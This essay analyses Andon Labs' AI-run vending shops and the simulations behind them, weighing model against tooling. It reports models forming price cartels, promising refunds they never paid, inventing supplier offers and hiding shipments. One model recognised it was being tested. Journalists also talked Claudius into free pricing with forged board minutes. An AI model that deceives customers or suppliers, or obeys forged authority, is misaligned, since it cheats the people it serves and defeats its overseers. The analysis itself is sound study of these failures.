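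Sonnet got no reply, because Andon Labs hadn't programmed one. When the program sent its routine reminders to continue the mission, Sonnet answered that the business was dead and now a matter for law enforcement. Later it wrote that the laws of physics made the business impossible, and by the end it was returning blank messages. It claimed that $24 had been stolen, the total of twelve daily fees.

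The scaffolding was partly to blame. It gave the agent a delivery date without a time, offered no way to quit, and repeated the same reminder hundreds of times to a model that had already misread its situation. Several models from different companies made the same mistake, which also suggests that the setup contributed to it. But the human avoided the mistake with the same tools, and the models sometimes did too. Gemini 2.0 Flash even recovered after hundreds of despairing messages. It had begun to narrate its own story in the third person, and while doing so it noticed the date on a delivery email, realised that the goods had arrived after its attempt to restock, and started selling again.

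### Did the agents run out of memory?

Forgetting could explain several of Claudius's mistakes, including its return to offering discount codes. Backlund and Petersson tested the role of memory in the simulation in two ways, and neither test supports the idea that the agents simply needed more memory.

GPT-4o mini was first tested with context windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. The agents with larger windows did worse, perhaps because it is harder for a model to pick out what matters from a longer history. The agents with smaller windows didn't use their notes noticeably more to make up for the shorter history.

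They also compared the day each of nine models' memory filled up with the day that model stopped selling. If a full memory caused the collapse, the two days should have been close together. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's memory filled on day 51, on average, and it kept selling until day 102. Haiku stopped selling on day 8, more than three weeks before its memory was full. Across the nine models, the correlation between the two days was 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

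That correlation depends heavily on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25, but its memory didn't fill until day 111. Leaving it out raises the correlation for the other eight to about 0.81. Even this wouldn't prove that full memories stop sales. A model that writes little each day takes longer to fill its memory and also gets through more simulated days before its 2,000 messages run out, so both dates would tend to be later anyway. Sonnet's 51 extra days of sales are better evidence that a full memory needn't make the business fail.

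Backlund recalled on Latent Space that very full context windows caused the trouble. That explanation fits the experiment with GPT-4o mini but not the long gap for Sonnet. Perhaps a large amount of old text makes mistakes more likely without determining when they happen.

These results make it doubtful that a bigger context window would have saved Claudius's shop. Claudius may still have forgotten particular things, such as the price of a tungsten cube or its promise to stop giving discounts, because neither test measured whether the agent had lost the fact it needed when it made a mistake. In the simulation, Sonnet saved long daily summaries but never retrieved them, so storage wasn't the limit. A larger notebook wouldn't address that problem, but showing the agent an item's cost whenever it sets a price would.

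### A harder test and much better scores

Andon Labs has since replaced the original simulation with Vending-Bench 2. The agent still starts with $500, but it now has a full simulated year, and its score is its final account balance. Suppliers may try to overcharge it or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and customers can demand refunds. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, Andon Labs added these complications based on what it had learned from its real machines.

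In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard with an average of just over $8,000. By late September, GPT-6 Astra was first with $15,514.70, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,181.87 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,936.76. The two Claude models are only $245 apart, well within Opus 5's margin of ±$2,094, so their order means little. Days later, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added GPT-6 Sol at $14,428, Grok 4.7 at $10,537 and Opus 5.5 at $9,235.

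These scores can't be compared directly with those of 2025, because the run length, scoring and scaffolding all changed. But the collapses seen in the first version have largely disappeared, and Backlund says models now survive the full year all the time. In the second version, every model has the same scaffolding, and the best one earns far more than others that also stay in business all year, so long-term steadiness is no longer the main difference between them.

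Models probably still have a lot of room to improve. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times Astra's score. Petersson calls the figure a best guess at what a decent human would do, whereas the $844.05 in the original test came from a person running the business.

Andon Labs' founders have also considered letting each model build its own scaffolding. Backlund says that when they tried this in a similar business, the models were very bad at working out which tools they needed. When asked for a way to track stock, the models tended to produce elaborate systems full of things they didn't use. A more capable Claudius might therefore still have depended on people to give it good tools.

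One recent result also casts doubt on how well the simulation measures business skill in newer models. In November 2026, *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had recognised the test. The model recalled from the paper that every product had an elasticity, a reference price and base sales. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was staged and that a customer's complaint was a test question. It still came twelfth, placing orders too small to get wholesale prices and bargaining weakly. Its suspicion may have made it timid, but the published remarks don't establish that.

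### Profits from lying

The higher-scoring models also behaved in ways that would get a human manager sacked. Most of the examples come from Vending-Bench Arena, a version in which several agents run competing machines at the same location and can email one another.

Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. According to Futurism, it also directed competitors to expensive suppliers and denied doing so months later. In another case, discussed in the Latent Space interview, a customer asked for a refund of about $3.50 on a faulty product. Opus 4.6 reasoned that every dollar mattered, told the customer that the refund was coming, and never paid it.

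In June 2026, Petersson said that Claude models had behaved like this ever since, while OpenAI's models behaved well or were better at hiding it. A later Arena series made that contrast less clear. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks below $2.15 a bottle, then charged $2.14 itself. Inc. Russia reports that Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the price the next day, Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty for breaking the agreement. Over the whole series, Opus 5 broke eleven agreements with competitors, Sol two, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, one. Opus also invented cheaper offers from rival suppliers to bargain prices down. It never lied to customers directly, but it deliberately ignored valid refund requests. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported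 the same results to the vending trade.

The three models tested in September 2026 did not collude, but all of them deceived suppliers. According to Andon Labs, Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

The models in the summer series knew that they were in a simulation, and Inc. Russia notes that the researchers saw their findings more as individual observations than as a firm basis for ranking the models' reliability. Petersson still thinks the results matter, because people can generally tell a game from real life and nobody has shown that models can. The simulation may also reward bad conduct too much. A Latent Space host pointed out that the simulation had no consequences for lying about a refund. In an office where everyone shares a chat channel, cheating one customer out of $3.50 could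 cost the shop much more than that.

Claudius had almost the opposite problem. In spring 2025 it gave discounts and free goods to anyone who pressed it, while some of its successors withhold money they owe customers. So giving in to customers isn't a fixed property of language models, or even of Claude models. But a high score on Vending-Bench 2 doesn't show that the newer models have learned when a concession is good business, because a model that refuses every request also avoids losing money on discounts.

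### Twenty machines and a fixed set of rules

*AutoVend*, from October 2026, puts the agent in charge of 20 machines for 180 simulated days. The agent starts with 40,000 yuan, a catalogue of 1,372 products and one shared warehouse. Orders take about three days to arrive, and each visit to restock a machine costs 35 yuan. Goods expire after 30 or 90 days, and selling an expired item brings a fine of 1,000 yuan. A formula again simulates the customers, but this one draws on sales records from 99 real machines. When the researchers tested it on weeks of sales they had held back, its predicted total was within 0.7 per cent of the real figure. They had no such check on how customers react to prices, and set that part by assumption.

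Five recent models ran the business three times each. The researchers also wrote a program to run it by fixed rules, without a language model. The program estimates demand from the past 30 days, sets a stock target that balances lost sales against waste, refills the machines weekly, and adjusts prices through small trials.

| Who ran the business | Final net assets (thousand yuan) | Quality of product range | Daily profit lost per machine through pricing (yuan) |
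|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309.35 | 0.992 | 30.18 |
| Fixed rules | 210.97 | 1.034 | 4.32 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148.43 | 0.817 | 2.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133.92 | 0.622 | 4.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103.04 | 0.500 | 1.32 |
| Kimi K3 | 91.52 | 0.661 | 3.29 |

All fifteen runs by language models made money. GPT-6.1 Sol was the only model to beat the fixed rules, and it did so in all three of its runs. It cost about 80 times as much to run as DeepSeek, and its assets grew not quite three times as much. Three runs per model in one simulated world is a small sample, but the difference between GPT-6.1 Sol and the other models is unlikely to be due to chance within that world.

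Claude Sonnet 5.5 lost the least money through pricing, which was Claudius's most expensive weakness. The measure takes the stock as given, so it reflects only how well the agent priced what it had chosen to sell. Sonnet 5.5 had the weakest range of products, and its machines were completely empty on a quarter of machine-days, often while the right goods sat in the warehouse. A Claude model apparently sets sensible prices when it can look up every cost and its customers never argue. This somewhat supports blaming Claudius's scaffolding and customers, although Sonnet 5.5 is also a much newer model than the one in the office.

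Some of the failures look like those from 2025. On day 170 of one run, Kimi K3 tried to send products to seven machines, and the program rejected all 49 instructions because the warehouse didn't have enough of those products. An order was still on its way, so Kimi ended the day and waited for it, which the older models had failed to do. In another run, it bought the same bundle of 21 products six times in five weeks, including 80 more units of a product when it already had 2,158. DeepSeek once paid for a visit to put four items into a machine that had earned 5.14 yuan in profit since the day before.

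GLM-5.3-Flash provides the closest parallel to Claudius's relapse over discounts. On day 163 it issued four instructions, each to send out four units of a product when only three remained. It corrected the mistake at once by sending those three to one machine. Five days later it issued the same four impossible instructions and made the same correction, even though it had a notebook that lasted for the whole run. More generally, assets grew more slowly late in the run than early on in 13 of the 15 cases. The researchers caution that conditions had changed by then, so this doesn't prove the agents failed to learn.

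The success of the fixed rules suggests that ordinary software should do some of the shopkeeper's work. Counting stock, setting reorder levels and tracking deliveries in transit don't require a language model, and four of the five models did the whole job worse than a program that did these things consistently. But the program can only respond to numbers, so it couldn't have found a Dutch supplier of chocolate milk or understood an employee's request for a tungsten cube.

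### Customers who can't ask for a discount

Customers in the original simulation buy at the listed price or not at all. They can't send a message, invent a discount code, complain that a colleague paid less, or order something that isn't in the machine. *AutoVend* uses a more realistic demand formula, but its customers can't send messages either. Vending-Bench 2 lets customers write in for refunds, which tests only a small part of what Claudius faced from Anthropic's staff.

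The simulation's designers noticed the gap as soon as they moved to the office. Backlund said on Latent Space, when asked how people differed from the simulation, that "humans are just out of distribution", meaning that they do things unlike anything in the data or tests that prepared the system. The host remarked that Anthropic's employees were trying to test Claude, and Petersson added that they were a very narrow group of people. Backlund says the unplanned special orders on Slack produced most of the engagement and the insights. Custom orders then became a normal part of the business. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven machines with more than 500 users, who could request new items and place special orders through Slack.

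The simulations are limited evidence about Claudius's worst sales, because no Vending-Bench score measures how a model prices a one-off request while the customer argues with it.

Still, the move from the simulation to the office mainly changed the setting. Most of the code stayed the same, and the model was the successor of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The older model had made a large profit on average in the simulation, while the office shop lost money. That loss alone proves little, because two of the older model's five simulated runs didn't make money either, and the office had free drinks next door and a labour fee of unknown size.

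The simulated shops that failed generally stopped trading after a mix-up over a delivery, whereas Claudius kept its shop stocked and open for five weeks and lost money on the prices it gave to people who could talk to it. GPT-4o mini's low prices show that a model can undercharge without any encouragement, but the simulated customers could not have persuaded Claudius to give away items such as a tungsten cube.

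## Real shops after phase one: what changed when the setup changed

Unlike the simulated customers, customers in the later real shops could argue with the shopkeeper. Anthropic and Andon Labs kept the office shop open after phase one, rebuilt it while it was running, and then let a newspaper try both versions. Andon Labs also opened a street shop. Claudius did much better in the rebuilt office shop, which is the main evidence for Anthropic's view that phase one failed because Claudius lacked good tools. But Anthropic had also replaced the model, so better tools may not explain all of the improvement.

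### What Anthropic and Andon Labs changed

Phase two ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic rewrote the instructions and added tools, most of which match a particular problem from phase one. It didn't train either model to be a shopkeeper or add new defences against manipulation.

| Change in phase two | Phase-one problem it could prevent | Part changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5 | Possibly any of them | Model |
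| Purchase cost always in view | Selling stock for less than the shop paid | Scaffolding |
| Compulsory check of price and delivery time | Low quotes for special orders | Scaffolding |
| Web browser and deeper product research | Poor estimates of a new product's cost | Scaffolding |
| Customer records | Losing track of orders | Scaffolding |
| Payment links | Buying goods before the customer had paid | Scaffolding |
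| Reminders | Forgetting an offer such as the $100 for Irn-Bru | Scaffolding |
| Seymour Cash, an AI chief executive | Discounts and giveaways | Scaffolding |
| Clothius, a separate agent for merchandise | Handling too many kinds of request at once | Scaffolding |

Claudius also got a second machine in San Francisco and new shops in Anthropic's New York and London offices. Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine, which made some tungsten cubes profitable.

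Anthropic ranks the compulsory checks among the most effective changes. They tended to raise prices and lengthen delivery estimates, as one would expect if Claudius had been quoting prices too low and promising delivery too soon. But the checks relied on the new research tools, since a rule to confirm the price is much less useful to an agent that can't open the seller's page. So it's hard to say which part of the new scaffolding was responsible for the improvement, even before considering the model's effect.

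Clothius designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other branded goods, leaving Claudius to concentrate on food and drink. Anthropic thinks this worked partly because the two roles were clearly separate. That fits Backlund's complaint that the original agent had to switch between many half-finished special orders. But the merchandise may also have been easier to sell at a profit than metal cubes.

### From losses to profits

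Anthropic reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as phase two went on. Its chart of weekly results covers March to December 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes heavy losses in April and May, then a profit every week from October.

The earlier chart of net value stopped on 17 April, so the losses in May suggest that the shop kept losing money after the period covered by the best-known accounts of phase one. Some of the cube losses that seemed too large for that chart may date from these later weeks.

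The timing is weak evidence that the model mattered. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025, just before the unbroken run of profits began. But the company hasn't said when Claudius switched to the new model, and it kept changing the tools throughout. Cash's arrival matches the start of that run less closely. In one message, Cash gave Claudius a revenue target for the third quarter, so Cash was presumably in charge by September, before the shop became steadily profitable.

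The chart also combines all the shops, so it can't show whether the original shop in San Francisco recovered. Customers in New York and London hadn't spent months learning how to get discounts out of Claudius. If they mostly paid the asking price, their purchases could have made the total profitable while the San Francisco shop was still losing money.

Product margins are a more direct check on whether Claudius's pricing had improved. The best seller, an Anthropic-branded stress ball, had a margin of over 40 per cent by The Decoder's reading of Anthropic's chart. Hats with the shop's name on them lost about 50 per cent. If the chart measures profit as a share of the selling price, a hat that sold for $10 had cost the shop $15. Anthropic admits it isn't entirely sure why the hats were so cheap.

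A newer model with better tools still sold the hats at a serious loss. An owner might do this on purpose, since a hat with the shop's name on it is also an advertisement, but nobody reports that this was the plan. The improved inventory system may also have covered only Claudius's stock, not Clothius's made-to-order goods. If neither explanation applies, the hats are evidence against the idea that Claudius would have priced the cubes sensibly if it had seen what they cost.

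### A boss with the same habits

Seymour Cash's job was to pressure Claudius to perform. It could set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel for the two agents. In one message, Cash required its approval for all financial decisions and banned margins below 50 per cent. The shop's best-selling stress ball probably sold at a lower margin than that, which would have violated the ban if it was still in force.

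The same message contained an arithmetic error. Cash put revenue so far at $2,649.20 and the target at $15,000, but gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80. The $63.55 difference hardly matters in a motivational message, but an ordinary spreadsheet would have calculated the gap correctly.

After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic published these changes without the starting numbers, so we can't tell from them whether the shop was giving away less overall. Here are two invented shops that both fit the changes, assuming that the average value of each type of concession stayed the same.

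| Type of concession | Reported change | Shop A, before and after | Shop B, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts | Down about 80% | $200 → $40 | $200 → $40 |
| Free items | Halved | $100 → $50 | $100 → $50 |
| Refunds | Tripled | $50 → $150 | $100 → $300 |
| Store credits | Doubled | $50 → $100 | $100 → $200 |
| Total | | $400 → $340 | $500 → $590 |

Shop A saves $60 and Shop B loses another $90, and the only difference between them is how common refunds and credits were at the start. Some refunds were no doubt fair, because even a well-run shop sometimes delivers the wrong thing, and more sales bring more refunds. Anthropic still treats the refunds as a replacement for the discounts, and a worse one, because a refund gives up all the revenue from a sale instead of part of it.

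Cash also ruled on Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently. It refused over a hundred of them but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects that the shop began making money despite having Cash as its chief executive.

Cash was a poor test of whether supervision could have saved phase one, because it ran on the same model as Claudius. A supervisor is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the agent it supervises. Suppose Claudius wrongly agrees to 30 out of 100 bad requests. A supervisor that errs as often, but independently of Claudius, would let 9 of them through. One that makes exactly the same mistakes would let all 30 through. Anthropic says Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots, which puts it closer to the second case.

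Its high approval rate therefore doesn't show that a stricter supervisor would have failed. A different model might have refused more often.

The fall in discounts doesn't show that Cash's judgement helped. Having to ask for approval may have discouraged Claudius from offering discounts, whatever answer it got. Anthropic could have tested this by replacing Cash with a program that approved eight requests in nine at random. If discounts had fallen just as far, the need to ask would have explained the fall better than Cash's judgement. Better prompts may also have contributed to the fall.

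The new boss, Cash, gave Claudius someone besides its customers to agree with. The two agents sometimes chatted all night and drifted into exchanges about "eternal transcendence", a problem that couldn't have occurred in phase one. Anthropic eventually stopped this with firmer prompts.

### Two results out of four

To separate the model from the scaffolding, Anthropic would need four results, one for each combination of old and new. It has published two.

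| | Phase-one scaffolding | Phase-two scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Phase one: lost $200–250 in five weeks | No published result |
| Claude Sonnet 4 or 4.5 | No published result | Phase two: profitable every week from October |

Both the model and the tools changed between phase one and phase two, so comparing the phases doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. Anthropic says there was no clean boundary between the phases, and a new model may have run with mostly old tools for a few weeks in the summer, but the published results don't report that period separately.

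Anthropic's staff had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, so the shop could have become profitable even if Claudius had not become a better shopkeeper.

These invented weekly profits show how three different causes could produce the same two results. In each row, only one cause has any effect.

| What really made the difference | Old shop, spring | Old shop, autumn | New model only, autumn | New scaffolding only, autumn | Both new, autumn |
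|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | −$50 | −$50 | $100 | −$50 | $100 |
| The scaffolding | −$50 | −$50 | −$50 | $100 | $100 |
| Customers tiring of haggling | −$50 | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Anthropic observed only what is in the first and last columns, which are identical in all three rows. Those observations can't show whether better tools, the new model or bored customers made the shop profitable, because all three explanations predict a loss in spring and a profit in autumn.

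The causes probably worked together. Suppose that in the same autumn weeks the old shop would still have lost $50, the new model alone would have cut the loss to $20, the new scaffolding alone would have made $40, and both together made $100. If we add the model first, it seems to contribute $30 and the scaffolding $120, but if we add the scaffolding first, it seems to contribute $90 and the model $60. Even with all four results, there may be no single answer to how much of the improvement came from each.

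The most useful missing result would come from testing Sonnet 3.7 with the phase-two tools. If the old model had then stopped selling below cost, Anthropic's original explanation would look right. If it had kept quoting low prices even when it could see the cost, the fault would lie mostly with the model. Anthropic could have run this test in late 2025, because it was still using Sonnet 3.7 for the newspaper trial that November.

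The Decoder goes further than the evidence allows in concluding that structure drives profitability more than raw intelligence. The best support for this conclusion is the kind of change Anthropic found effective, such as making Claudius look up a price. That directly addresses the mistake that lost money on the cubes, so it very likely made some difference. But a newer model might have looked up the price without being told to.

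### The tricks that still worked

Failures that continued after the rebuild are in one way more informative than those that stopped, because they show that neither the newer model nor the new tools were enough to prevent them. When a failure stopped, any of the changes could be responsible.

According to Anthropic, Claudius got much better at good-faith business, such as finding a product, setting a reasonable price and completing the sale. Employees who wanted to trick it could still do so easily. In phase one, customers had invented earlier promises and discount codes. In phase two, an employee claimed that a whole part of the company had voted to name the chief executive "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted this without evidence. The same person then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", after a colleague named Mihir. Claudius confused choosing a name with choosing a chief executive,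 and announced that Mihir was now in charge. The people running the experiment had to restore Cash as chief executive.

Another employee asked for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash looked up suppliers, found a range of $0.50 to $0.80 a pound and proposed $0.65 for 400 pounds. The employee would buy the onions directly, and the shop would pay the difference if the market price was higher. The shop would owe $60 if onions reached $0.80 and would collect money if the price fell, but it charged nothing for taking on the risk and had no business reason to bet on onions. A colleague then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures, and Cash cancelled the deal.

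The agents researched the price this time, unlike with the cube quotes in phase one. They followed the new procedure and got a sensible number, but didn't check whether a snack shop should be making the deal. A competent manager might not have known about the onion law, but would probably have wondered what the shop would gain.

When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It had no authority to hire anyone. As with the Coke Zero, Claudius was missing a fact that was easy to check, but this time it backed down when someone corrected it.

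These cases suggest that not knowing its costs wasn't Claudius's only problem in phase one. Seeing purchase prices doesn't help an agent decide whether a customer is telling the truth. But employees had moved on to new tricks, so phase two's mistakes don't prove that Claudius would still have fallen for the old ones.

### The old and new shops in a newsroom

Anthropic's own staff were losing interest in attacking Claudius, so the company next sent it to The Wall Street Journal. Joanna Stern, the columnist who hosted the machine, describes the three-week trial in an article carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima. The machine was a cabinet with a fridge attached and a touch screen for payment. It had no sensors, and Stern stocked it and logged the contents herself.

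She confirms that the first version ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model used in phase one, and the second on Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic and Andon Labs replaced the first version after a week with the second, which also had Cash as its chief executive. The trial therefore changed the model and the setup together, as the office comparison had, but both versions ran in the same newsroom.

At first only a handful of people could write to Claudius, and it stuck closely to the rules. Then Stern opened the Slack channel to nearly 70 journalists. The investigative reporter Katherine Long spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, until it announced an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All" meant to last a day. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, then cited a fake company rule and told Claudius to stop charging, and it set every price to zero.

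Claudius also approved a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some bottles of wine, all of which it gave away. By then it had lost more than $1,000, several times what the office shop lost in phase one's five weeks. The newspaper returned the PlayStation, which may be why Slashdot's headline put the loss at hundreds of dollars. Claudius made up details again, sending one journalist to look for cash it said it had left for her beside the machine.

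During this first week, the number of customers grew while the model and scaffolding apparently stayed the same, and Claudius went from enforcing its rules to abandoning them. This comes close to a test in which only the setting changes, and it supports the view that phase one's customers were part of the problem.

It is less clear why the crowd made a difference. More customers make more attempts, and one success can make everything free for everyone. They also produce more text. Anthropic and Andon Labs told Stern that Claudius might have unravelled because its context window had filled up, making it easier to lose track of its goals and rules. Stern's week changed both the number of people and the amount of text, but a trial with a few very talkative reporters could help separate their effects.

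The second version began well. Cash ended the free promotion, and Claudius again rejected special requests and calls for lower prices. Then Long came back with a PDF that supposedly proved the shop was a public-benefit corporation whose purpose included "fun, joy and excitement" for the newspaper's staff. She also provided forged board minutes that suspended Cash's approval powers and all for-profit sales. Claudius told Cash, and after the two agents discussed it, Cash accepted the decision and everything was free again.

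The office comparison probably makes phase two look better than it was, because the customers had grown tired. The newsroom trial may make it look worse, because the journalists had already practised on the first version for a week. Long forged documents the second time, whereas a made-up rule had been enough for Barry, so there is some evidence of progress. Graham, the head of Anthropic's red team, told Stern that earlier models would have done far worse. He also said that the model in the experiment had fewer guardrails than those Anthropic offers its users, which makes the trial a less reliable guide to how an ordinary Claude model would behave.

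Both versions still ended with everything priced at zero. The tools that had helped most in the office gave little protection here. Seeing that a bag of crisps cost the shop $1 doesn't help if Claudius believes its board has ordered it to give the crisps away. Claudius needed a way to check who was on the board, or a checkout that wouldn't accept a price of zero.

### A shop on the high street

Andon Market, a boutique that Andon Labs opened in San Francisco in April 2026, is a much looser comparison. Its manager is an AI agent called Luna, which initially ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, started with $100,000 and a corporate credit card, and hired two human employees. The scaffolding was different too. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs' shops and cafés each have a lead agent, with other agents under it for buying, logistics and messages to customers.

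World Journal's *AI當老闆也會炒人 全美首店開業4個月卻虧4萬元* reported that the shop had lost $40,000 by mid-August. A month later, etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reported that after about five months the shop had just over $60,000 of its budget left and revenue of around $20,000.

We can learn little from these losses about whether Luna repeats Claudius's pricing mistakes, because sales wouldn't have covered the rent even if all its stock had been free. The shop took in $20,000 in five months, or $4,000 a month, while the rent alone is $7,500 a month, according to Observer. The founders never expected the shop to be lucrative, according to SFist (2026).

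Etailment reports that Andon Labs owed Anthropic about $20,000 for the AI itself over the same period, roughly as much as the shop took from customers. Luna manages staff, a bank account and security cameras, so it presumably uses far more computing than Claudius did. But phase one's account left out the cost of running the model, and the figure shows how large that cost can be for an AI-run shop.

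Selling below cost doesn't seem to have recurred. Backlund told Observer that Luna had done well at setting prices, and in the clearest reported error it overcharged, asking $48 for a copy of *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* that normally sells for $25. Reports of the shop don't describe many discount codes either. Most customers walk in to buy something and have no shared Slack channel where they can compare deals, so the setting may be as good an explanation as the newer model.

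Some stock problems were new. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports that Luna kept over-ordering candles and that the shop had no price tags when The New York Times visited in April. Claudius had less opportunity to over-order because it had one fridge and mostly ordered what people requested.

Invented details appeared again. Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026) reports that Luna told callers it had ordered tea from a particular supplier, although the shop doesn't sell tea. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-written incident summary, also says that Luna lied about what it had done in the shop. But nobody reports a repeat of the blazer episode. When a job applicant remarked that the camera was off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face.

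The closest parallel to phase one is an attendance policy that Luna wrote after the shop opened and then forgot (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Luna took no action for months while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (News Anyway, 2026) reports that Andon Labs eventually prompted Luna to search its memory for existing policies and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out.

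This resembles Claudius's return to discount codes within days of promising to stop. Luna's policy could affect its decision once Luna had looked for it, which supports the idea that Claudius resumed the codes because it forgot its promise. The evidence is weak, though, because the question about the employee's fit may have hinted at the answer Andon Labs expected.

Luna was still lenient after moving to a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, by July. That month, an employee warned that they would be half an hour late and then opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna recorded "no issue". Petersson said in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* that the founders planned to change models as better ones came out, so the shop's overall results can't isolate the effect of any one model. For the dismissal, however, Andon Labs replayed the same scenario with seven frontier models,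 changing only the model. A similar replay of Claudius's first cube quote, with and without the purchase cost in view, would test whether seeing the cost prevents phase one's most expensive mistake.
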